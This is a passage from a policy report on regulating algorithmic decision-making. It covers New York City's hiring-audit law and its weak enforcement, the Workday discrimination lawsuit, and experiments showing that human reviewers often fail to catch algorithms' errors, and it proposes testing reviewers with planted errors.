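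For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell students searched for employers' audits and notices in October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect. Most of the employers had hired recent Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed as a job seeker might. The researchers then checked what the students had found and asked the employers for corrections.

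| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample leans towards graduate jobs, and the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

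The 14 employers that had published an audit were about 5% of the 267 advertising in the city, but the researchers couldn't calculate a compliance rate because they didn't know how many of the 267 used a tool that the law covers. The rate would be 100% if only those 14 did and about 10% if 134 did.

An employer might have no published audit because it doesn't use such a tool, or because it has decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report somewhere the students didn't find. It might also be breaking the law, either because it doesn't know about the law or because it is hiding the result of an audit. The public can therefore confirm that some employers have complied but can't identify those that haven't, a situation the researchers call "null compliance."

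Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well have been right, but nobody outside those firms could check. One employer said it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law. That removes the tools' bias from those decisions, but the people who replace them may be more or less biased than the tools were.

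Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Auditors left out further ratios, about a fifth of the total, because the groups were too small. Many of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous applicants.

There is good reason to suspect that employers held back bad results. In a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditing firms had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then refused to publish the audit. One employer in the city removed a report showing two ratios below 0.8, though possibly because it had stopped using the tool. None of this shows how common it is to withhold results, but the published ratios are clearly a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

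### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report.

The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

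How the department chose the companies matters as much as the problems it missed. It took them from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the ACLU, so it checked only companies that had at least tried to comply and left out those that had published nothing. A hospital makes a similar mistake if it follows up only the patients its software has flagged.

The complaints system was unlikely to find those employers either. Auditors tested the city's 311 helpline by calling about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports that 3 of 12 calls went to the right place and that there were two complaints in two years. Twelve calls are too few for a precise failure rate, but the failures were serious. Timko and Schmidt report that staff told one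 caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Two complaints are almost no evidence of how common non-compliance is, because a rejected applicant usually can't know whether an employer used a covered tool, let alone how much weight it gave the score.

The department also said it lacked resources. *Null Compliance* argues that Local Law 144 gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it. At the least, the department could have asked large employers with no published audit whether they used a covered tool.

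### What the city has changed

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to clarify its instructions for complaints, improve training and tracking, use the city's technology experts more, and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It also said it would use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

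Those changes should help the department handle the cases it already knows about. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff identified. The city could therefore make every improvement it promised and still not learn which employers were avoiding the law.

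Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the FTC, became commissioner in early 2026, after that response. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A better-funded department could do the proactive work that the previous leadership declined to do.

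The law's definition of a covered tool is a harder problem because more inspectors can't fix it. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithms affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but does not change Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. It also recommends a central register of audits in a common format. These changes would let the city list the employers that owe an audit and see which of them are missing from the register.

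### Liability for results

Discrimination lawsuits address whether a gap between groups is acceptable, a question Local Law 144 leaves open. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American test of such a suit over hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

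Workday argued that employers make the decisions and that it only supplies the software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had said its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications during the period in question. She did not decide in either order whether the tools discriminate.

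Local Law 144 could not have dealt with most of this dispute. Its audits don't cover age or disability, so every employer using a tool could publish excellent ratios for sex and race while the tool screened out older people. The law also puts its duties on employers, most of whom rent their tools. As *Null Compliance* points out, the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. If courts accept the agency argument, the software vendors, who can change the models, will have a reason to do so.

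But a lawsuit is a slow way to check an algorithm. Mobley applied for many jobs before he found a pattern worth suing over, and the case took more than two years to reach a preliminary ruling on who could join it. To win, he would also have to prove a disparity using data that Workday and its customers hold. Published audits could make such cases easier to bring. Local Law 144 was supposed to work partly in this way, and it is one reason employers don't want to publish their audits.

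Some states have since combined liability with process rules. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026 Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited discriminatory uses. The ban covers AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. California's rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years and make bias testing relevant evidence in a discrimination case. This gives employers more reason to test, since a good-faith effort may help their defence. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes growing attention from the state's regulators.

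### Auditing the whole hiring process

An audit can also miss discrimination by looking at only one part of the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines Barcelona Activa, a public agency that matches job seekers with employers. An agency analyst turns an employer's requirements into search terms, runs them through the commercial platform TalentClue, and chooses a shortlist from the results. The employer then makes the final decision. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

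Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. That implies an impact ratio of about 0.93, well above four-fifths, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The shortlists looked different once Galdón-Clavell separated the jobs by pay and hours:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
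| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid jobs but worse for other jobs. In 15 of 20 sectors, the process also matched women with lower-paid vacancies. The US Supreme Court addressed part of this problem in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), when it held that an employer can't excuse a discriminatory step in a promotion process by pointing to a balanced final result.

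People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce but were absent from the data. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by age and sex, and nobody records which filters they use. Filtering could explain the absence, but so could a failure to register older people or a data-cleaning rule. An audit that compared only the candidates in the system would not have revealed that this age group was missing.

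The evidence is stronger on where the gaps appear than on what caused them. The agency had no usable data on candidates' qualifications, and 24% of records didn't give a gender. Galdón-Clavell couldn't separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the pool of candidates. The significance tests also count each pairing, and one person can appear in many, so the results are less certain than the huge sample suggests. Some groups were also small. The ratio of 0.295 for non-binary candidates is based on only 285 records, about ten of which led to a shortlist.

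Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit under Local Law 144 would have found this system non-discriminatory. This is probably right about the gaps by salary and hours, which the law doesn't require auditors to examine, but it is less certain overall because a New York audit would measure selection at the tool's own stage and would have to include race. The law might not require an audit of this system at all, since a human analyst reviews the search results and chooses the shortlist.

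The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for everyone roughly halved over that period, which shrinks a gap in percentage points even if the ratio stays the same, so the agency may or may not have become fairer. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring because a single audit would have shown only one point in this change. Eticas, the firm behind the study, sells audits and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the yearly figures support it.

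### Employers' objections

Employers reasonably complain about the cost of audits. They must pay for a new one every year, even if the tool hasn't changed, and the software company usually holds the model and data that a thorough auditor would need. The city's rules reduce the burden by letting employers that use the same tool combine their data, as long as each contributes its own. But combining the data can hide one employer's bad results if the others' are good.

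The calculation is easy once an employer knows each applicant's group and whether they were selected. Collecting that information is harder, as the gaps in Barcelona's records suggest. It would make sense for the software company to pay for one detailed test of the model and for each employer to report its own selection rates, though New York would need a way to enforce this on companies outside the city.

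The EEOC has made a similar argument about cost in proposing to end an annual report on the make-up of companies' workforces. The law firm Seyfarth notes that this would eliminate the federal government's most comprehensive source of such data. Regulators would then have less data for comparing outcomes across employers.

Legal exposure is the more serious objection. An employer that publishes a low ratio gives future opponents evidence for a discrimination case, and Local Law 144 offers it no protection in return. Suppose an audit finds a ratio of 0.7, and publishing it would raise the chance of a $5 million lawsuit by 2 percentage points. Withholding it for a year could bring a penalty of up to $547,500 for a single violation, but the employer thinks it has only a 1% chance of getting caught. The expected costs are:

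Publish: 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $100,000

Withhold: 0.01 × $547,500 = $5,475

An employer that cared only about money would hide the audit or avoid commissioning one. Coglianese and Lazer identified this problem in rules that make firms look for their own failings. Such an employer would comply if the chance of getting caught rose above about 18%, so weak enforcement is especially damaging to a disclosure law.

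Supporters of disclosure can reply that the audit doesn't create the liability. A tool that unlawfully rejects women does so whether or not anyone calculates the ratio, and an employer that finds the problem early can fix it before more people have a claim. That is a good argument for auditing but a weaker one for publishing the results, because a private audit would give the employer the same benefit.

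Lawmakers could offer a safe harbour that protects an employer from some legal claims if it publishes a bad audit result and corrects the tool within a set time. Employers would then have much less reason to hide audits. But applicants whom the tool had already rejected might lose their best evidence or their right to compensation. A narrower version could protect employers from penalties while leaving applicants free to sue, but it would do little about the lawsuits that employers fear most.

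*Null Compliance* suggests that an improved law could also set a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. This would turn Local Law 144 into a performance standard, and an employer whose tool did badly could no longer comply just by publishing the result. A flat limit of 0.8 would be a mistake, because a neutral tool would often fail it in a sample of a few hundred people. The limit would have to allow for chance, and auditors would have to apply it to each kind of job so that employers couldn't pass by pooling results from different jobs.

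A minimum ratio could also rule out a tool that improves on the recruiters it replaced. If the tool has a ratio of 0.75 and the recruiters had one of 0.65, banning it would leave the disadvantaged group worse off. Applicants who read a published audit cannot tell whether the tool is an improvement, because no law makes employers publish ratios for human reviewers. *Null Compliance* recommends requiring figures for the alternative as well, so employers would have to record recruiters' decisions by group before the software takes over.

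## Experiments on human review

A New York employer can avoid an audit by giving a person's judgement at least as much weight as its hiring software's score. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also relies on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Experiments have tested whether people do, using people who match faces, radiologists, lenders and recruiters. Reviewers often missed the machine's errors and overruled its correct answers, and many would have done better by simply accepting its advice. They were most useful when they had information the machine lacked.

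### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong ones but also overturns 10% of the right ones:

0.40 × 100 = 40 errors fixed

0.10 × 900 = 90 errors added

The total rises from 100 errors to 150. Review can still be worthwhile if a missed error does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a wrongful reversal (90 ÷ 40), before counting the reviewer's time. Police might accept that ratio, since losing two good leads is better than jailing an innocent person.

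The ratio depends heavily on how good the algorithm is. Here is the same reviewer with three different algorithms:

| Algorithm's errors per 1,000 | Errors fixed | Errors added | Errors after review | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 70 | 250 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 40 | 90 | 150 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 4 | 99 | 105 | 24.75 |

The reviewer improves the worst algorithm and makes the best one ten times less accurate. The best algorithm makes only 10 errors, so even a reviewer who caught them all would do net harm by overturning 2% of its correct decisions, if both kinds of mistake are equally serious. A review rule that makes sense for a crude system can therefore become harmful as the system improves.

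### Matching faces

Like Detroit's analysts, Australian passport officers check lists of lookalikes produced by face-search software. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people do this with real passport photos. For each list, the software chose eight faces from a database of over a million. In half the lists, one of the eight was an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick it out or say that it wasn't there.

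| Group | Number of people | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Years of service made no difference to accuracy. The examiners did much better, but they still got three lists in ten wrong, and only seven were tested. The test was hard partly because a third of the applicants were children and the matching photos were years old, and partly because the software found such close lookalikes. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had found similar problems when officers compared photos with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14% of the fraudulent photos.

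These participants saw no recommendation from the software. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 members of the public whether two photos showed the same person, then showed them an algorithm's answer and let them change their minds. Participants knew that the algorithm was right 92.3% of the time. They were right 65.3% of the time alone and 78.9% with its help.

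The algorithm's advice clearly helped the participants, but their oversight made its results worse. Over 1,000 decisions, the algorithm alone would have made 77 errors, while participants with the final say made 211. They rejected many of its correct answers. When it was wrong, they did worse after seeing its answer than before. Participants who had only been guessing switched to the algorithm's answer on 30% of the pairs it got right and 33% of those it got wrong, so they showed little sign of being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

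Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Reviewers can have this bias and still reject too much good advice, as these participants did. The bias also seems to get worse as the task gets harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found that people relied more on a face recognition algorithm when masks hid part of the faces (*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*).

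Hua and colleagues tested novices, who had at most ten seconds to view each pair and saw only six wrong answers from the algorithm. A trained examiner with plenty of time could do much better. But real reviewers may see errors far less often, and people are worse at spotting rare things. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly half of them when only a tenth of the pairs were.

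Mueller and colleagues then gave 110 Londoners an algorithm that made no mistakes on the test and told them it was more than 99.9% accurate, but none of them scored 100%. People who saw only the word "match" or "mismatch" became more inclined to declare a match than those who saw a similarity score. Showing reviewers the score may therefore be a simple way to reduce false matches.

Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected, and a second opinion is worth more if the reviewer hasn't seen the first. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were after seeing an earlier decision about them. That decision swayed the volunteers whether they thought it came from a computer or a person. In Detroit, two of the analyst's colleagues approved the match that led to Porcha Woodruff's arrest.

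### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. They randomly varied whether a radiologist also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average view of five experienced specialists as the correct answer.

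The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but on average made them no more accurate. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a patient didn't have a condition, and made them less accurate when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. Radiologists also treated the prediction as evidence independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

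This formula describes how the radiologists combined the two:

log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

The AI's evidence here means the odds it gives for this patient divided by the odds for a typical patient. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, the radiologist thinks this one has a 50% chance of it, and the AI's estimate is 30%. The AI's lower estimate is based on the same shadow the radiologist saw, so the radiologist should probably lower the 50%. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so a radiologist who forgets that both estimates rest on the same shadow takes the AI's as new evidence of disease. The formula gives a new estimate of about 59%.

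Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The Swedish mammography trial also used AI to divide the work, though its radiologists saw the AI's marks.

Radiologists might learn to use AI better with practice. Those in this experiment saw 50 worked examples beforehand, and 48% of them improved with the AI's help. The AI was an academic model from 2019. A better model would raise the potential gain, but radiologists who gave the model too little weight would still lose much of that gain.

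### Lenders who know the borrower

The best evidence for human discretion comes from a randomised experiment with 428 companies that let their business customers pay later (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019, *Machine + Man*). All the companies used the same scoring service, whose algorithm recommended a credit limit for each customer. Half also got an on-screen slider, with an instruction to adjust the limit to reflect their expertise and private information.

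Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more at the companies with the slider than at the others. The benefit came from privately owned customers with no social media accounts. The algorithm had little information about these customers. For listed customers and private ones with social media accounts, the slider made no measurable difference.

Where many lenders served the same customer, payment got worse at companies that had the slider. But orders also rose much more at those companies, so they may have accepted more risk to win sales. Review can therefore make an algorithm's measured results worse when the reviewer is pursuing a different goal.

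Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and some companies without the slider could already depart from the recommendation. The experiment compared more discretion with less, so it doesn't show how the algorithm would have done alone.

*Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, compared people with an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than people's loans. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones. This result counts against the common policy of automating easy cases and sending hard ones to a person.

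The two results are compatible, because a case can be complicated without the lender knowing anything extra about it. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in small-business lending. Loan officers added more to an AI's recommendations when they used "soft" information that is hard to put in a database, such as an impression of the owner. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

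Managers' instructions to reviewers may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

### Recruiters with a biased adviser

The European Commission's research centre tested whether human oversight of AI-supported decisions prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan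 or keep the money. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well on the sums or repaid the loan.

One group made decisions without AI. A second saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw recommendations from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

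Despite the warning, participants were no less likely to follow the biased model than the fair one. Professionals without AI tended to favour women, while those with the biased model favoured men. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans. Participants' own preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it.

The professionals didn't follow either model closely. Even when a model gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model's advice. The model's bias still affected their choices, but they ignored its advice too often to benefit from its accuracy.

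In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted feedback on their decisions and clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research team, concluded that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

Choosing strangers from a short list of traits is not much like recruitment, where people read CVs and meet candidates. Better evidence may take time. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who studied a real recruitment platform, note that few researchers have compared the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions.

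### Can a review rule do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight may leave the public worse off than having no oversight rule. Many laws allow an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. If people can't do that job, the condition doesn't protect anyone, but it still makes the algorithm look acceptable, so the agency faces fewer questions about whether it should use the system at all. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

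The promise of human judgement took the place of some other control in the Home Office's defence of its biased face search, in New York's audit rule, and in the FDA exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check.

Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works and to get public approval before they adopt an algorithm. That seems reasonable, given how badly reviewers did in most of these experiments.

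Defenders of human review can reply that it works under the right conditions. They have good evidence that independent information helps reviewers, as it did when radiologists used clinical histories and lenders used their knowledge of little-known customers.

Giving reviewers more time might plausibly help, but the evidence is weaker. When Hua and colleagues let people look at the photos for 10 seconds instead of 2, accuracy with the algorithm's help rose only from 77.6% to 79.8%. Ten seconds is still very short, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from careful study. Authority matters because a reviewer who can't stop a decision can't correct it. The officer in charge of Woodruff's case felt she lacked that authority.

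Another reply is that review has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU AI Act, also connects human oversight with accountability and empathy. Someone refused a loan may reasonably want a person to hear their side and answer for the decision. That is a good reason to keep a person involved, but not to test the algorithm less.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

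A regulator could find out whether review works by measuring the reviewers. White and colleagues suggested in their 2015 study that passport offices insert known matches into the lists that officers check. The same method, seeded-error testing, would work in many other jobs:

1. The tester collects cases with known answers and attaches a wrong recommendation to some and a right one to others.
2. The tester mixes them into the reviewer's ordinary work without saying which they are.
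3. The tester counts how many wrong recommendations the reviewer catches and how many right ones the reviewer overturns.
4. The tester withdraws the planted cases before anyone acts on them.

Both counts are necessary, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Suppose a regulator requires reviewers to catch at least 70% of planted errors and overturn no more than 3% of correct recommendations. If a reviewer who just meets both limits does equally well on real cases, the 1,000 decisions in the first example would end up with 57 errors instead of 100:

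100 − 70 + 27 = 57

A rule that only requires a person to review each decision is a process rule, and a reviewer can satisfy it by approving everything after a glance. Adding the two pass marks creates a performance standard for the reviewer. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for testing oversight while the Act was still a proposal. Article 14 requires providers to make people aware of automation bias, but it doesn't set how many errors those people must catch.

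The main practical problem is the number of cases needed to measure how many errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has scored 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%. If one case in 50 is a test and half the tests contain an error, a reviewer must review 10,000 cases to meet 100 planted errors. A regulator would therefore often have to judge a whole team at once, which could hide a bad reviewer.

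The planted errors must also resemble real ones. Face-matching algorithms tend to make errors on the same pairs that people find difficult, so a test full of obvious mismatches would make reviewers look better than they are. Frequent tests could also inflate the results by keeping reviewers unusually alert. The added alertness would be a benefit if the testing were permanent, but it would make a one-off test misleading.

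Discrimination is harder to plant, because a recruiter who picks the man in every close contest may not have made an identifiable mistake in any of them. The tester could instead submit pairs of applications that differ only in gender, or compare selection rates before and after review. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring both final outcomes and decisions to override the AI.

Test results would also help employers choose reviewers. Accuracy in the 2015 passport study ranged from 20% to 85%, and length of service didn't predict it. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that people who did well with an algorithm's help also tended to match faces well without it. Choosing people who match faces well could help more than another training course. If no available reviewer can pass the test, the regulator should judge the algorithm as if no one were checking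 it.

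## When each kind of rule worked

Researchers have tested human review in randomised experiments, but nobody has done the same for authorization, audit logs, published audits or performance standards. The evidence on those comes from individual cases, most of which have more than one plausible explanation. Process rules and performance standards both did better when someone outside the regulated organisation could see the results and act on bad ones, and this seems to have mattered more than the type of rule.

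### Authorization and logs

Authorization has been about as good as the evidence the approver had. The FDA approved mammogram software that did well on test images, but clinics later found no more cancers with it than without it. German supervisors approved bank models that ranked borrowers well but predicted too few defaults. Detroit requires a supervisor to confirm that there is independent evidence before a lineup. That rule looks more promising because the supervisor has something specific to look for.

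These cases show fairly clearly that approval can miss a serious flaw. They provide much less evidence of how much harm approval prevents, because nobody follows up the products and searches that never went ahead.

Approvers also skip steps when there is a lot to approve. The New York Police Department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025, and about a third went ahead without a supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Patch. Investigators also broke department policy by using photos of well-known people as stand-ins for suspects. Detroit, with about a thirteenth of New York's population, ran nine searches that year, so New York's police used the software over 200 times as often per resident.

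Logs helped outsiders find problems, but none of the cases shows that keeping a log reduced harm by itself. Logs helped most when they recorded both how often people used a system and what happened next. Few of the logs in these cases did, so outsiders usually couldn't use them to calculate an error rate.

### Human review

The experiments on review provide the strongest evidence on any of these controls. Most of the results are discouraging, and the exceptions are cases where reviewers had information the algorithm lacked.

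Police don't always use such information when they have it. New York officers arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a facial recognition search. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* quotes him saying that he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and that the man police wanted was 5 feet 6. Face-matching software doesn't measure height, so height was an obvious thing for a person to check.

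The Home Office relied on operators to keep a biased algorithm from harming anyone, but the National Physical Laboratory had excluded the operators' decisions from its test. Inspectors of police practice later found investigators who didn't know that a match needed corroboration. A regulator should therefore not count human review as a safeguard until someone has measured how well the reviewers do.

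### Measuring, publishing and setting a pass mark

Outside measurement exposed most of the serious problems in these cases, including the German banks' low predictions, the errors in American credit files and the missed sepsis cases. Requiring firms to arrange and publish their own measurements worked much less well. Researchers found audits from only 14 of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City. According to the State Comptroller's newsletter, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or post their audits. There is no evidence that the city's law reduced discrimination, though a version with serious enforcement might.

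Performance standards are the hardest control to judge because regulators have rarely tried them. None of the cases from the four fields involves a fixed, legally binding pass mark for an algorithm's performance in use. The British limit on false alerts from live cameras comes closest, and it helped to identify an unfair setting in Essex, but it is only guidance. The clearest example of a binding standard is the traffic-light test for banks' trading models. It is well designed, but that doesn't show that it made banks safer.

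Other industries have more experience, some of it bad. Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review that performance-based building rules in New Zealand contributed to a crisis involving up to nearly 90,000 leaky and mouldy buildings. Leaks can take years to appear, and by then many houses may have the same fault.

European carbon rules for cars relied on laboratory ratings that manufacturers supplied, and the gap between those ratings and performance on the road grew. The Cato Institute's *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies* interprets the growing gap as gaming.

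### The cases side by side

| Case | Type of rule | Could anyone observe the outcome? | How soon? | Who measured it? | What followed a failure? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit face searches, 2019 rules | Process | Partly, when a wrongful arrest came to light | Weeks or longer | No one routinely | Lawsuits, then stricter rules | Police followed the main steps and arrested an innocent woman |
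| Detroit face searches since 2024 | Process, with narrow bans | Partly | Weeks or longer | Police, who count searches but not errors | A court can enforce the rules, and officers can lose their jobs | 91% fewer searches in 2025 than in 2023; safety of each search unknown |
| British national face search | Match threshold chosen by police | Yes in a test, rarely in use | At once in a test | National Physical Laboratory | Police chiefs raised the threshold, then reversed the change | Bias remained |
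| British live cameras | Numerical limit in guidance | False alerts yes, misses rarely | Minutes | Mostly police | No fixed penalty, but Essex paused its cameras | Few false alerts, under a loose limit |
| Accuracy of US credit files | Process (reasonable procedures) | Yes | After a dispute | FTC, in a one-off study | Lawsuits over unreasonable procedures | Errors put 5% of people in a worse risk category |
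| Court records in US credit files | Process (required identifying details) | Compliance yes, accuracy less so | At once | Credit reporting companies | Companies had to drop records without the details | All civil judgments removed; effect on accuracy unknown |
| Effects test in US lending | Outcome metric with no fixed pass mark | Refusals yes, race often only by estimate | At once | Mostly lenders | Possible lawsuit or enforcement | Effect unknown; CFPB removed the test in 2026 |
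| German banks' credit models | Process (authorization and management-based) | Yes | A year | Banks, then outside researchers | Tighter limits on models, years later | Approved models predicted too few defaults |
| Banks' trading models | Performance standard | Yes | A day | Banks | Higher capital requirement | Well designed; effect on bank safety unclear |
| FDA Precertification pilot | Authorization of companies | Software faults yes, health benefit rarely | Varied | Companies and the FDA | None, since it stayed a pilot | No company certified |
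| Mammogram software approved in 1998 | Authorization of a product | Yes | A year | Outside researchers | No automatic penalty | No extra cancers found |
| First Epic sepsis model | No FDA review | Yes, but it depended on the definition of sepsis | Days | A university hospital | Critical studies, then a new version | Missed 67% of cases at that hospital |
| New York City hiring tools | Process (measure and publish) | Selection rates yes | At once | Auditors whom employers paid | Fines for not publishing, none for a low ratio | Researchers found audits from 18 of 391 employers |

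Some of the table fits the conditions Coglianese and Lazer propose. They suggest performance standards where outcomes are easy to measure, prescribed steps where firms are similar and their technology is stable, and management-based rules where neither applies. Trading losses appear daily, so a performance standard is practical. Wrongful arrests are hard to count, but a single police department does much the same task each time, and a strict procedure probably changed what Detroit's detectives did.

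The German banks fit less well, and they show that a regulator able to measure an outcome won't necessarily do so. The central bank could have measured the outcome from its own register, which held both the predictions and the defaults, but outside researchers exposed the shortfall.

Precertification is weak evidence against the theory, although it also looks like a failure in conditions that should favour management-based rules, since the companies were varied and their software changed quickly. The FDA lacked the legal power to launch the programme, and it could already test each product's clinical accuracy.

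Measurement is also harder for algorithms than the theory might suggest. Coglianese and Lazer count an outcome as measurable if the regulator can project it from something else, for example by calculating carbon dioxide emissions from inputs without a detector. That calculation works because burning a litre of a given fuel produces about the same amount of carbon dioxide everywhere. An algorithm's error rate can change with the hospital, the camera or the size of the database, so selected mammograms and sharp photos of volunteers were poor guides to results in use.

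The table suggests that for either kind of rule to work, someone independent must also be able to get the measurement, and a bad result must have consequences.

### Four possible lessons

**The cases only partly support the claim that narrow prohibitions that are easy to verify work better than general duties of care.** The precise requirement for identifying details led to the removal of civil judgments from American credit files, which a general duty had not done. Detroit's ban on holding a lineup based on a match alone is also much clearer than its old rule that a match was only a lead. But in both cases the evidence is about conduct, and nobody has shown that the harm fell.

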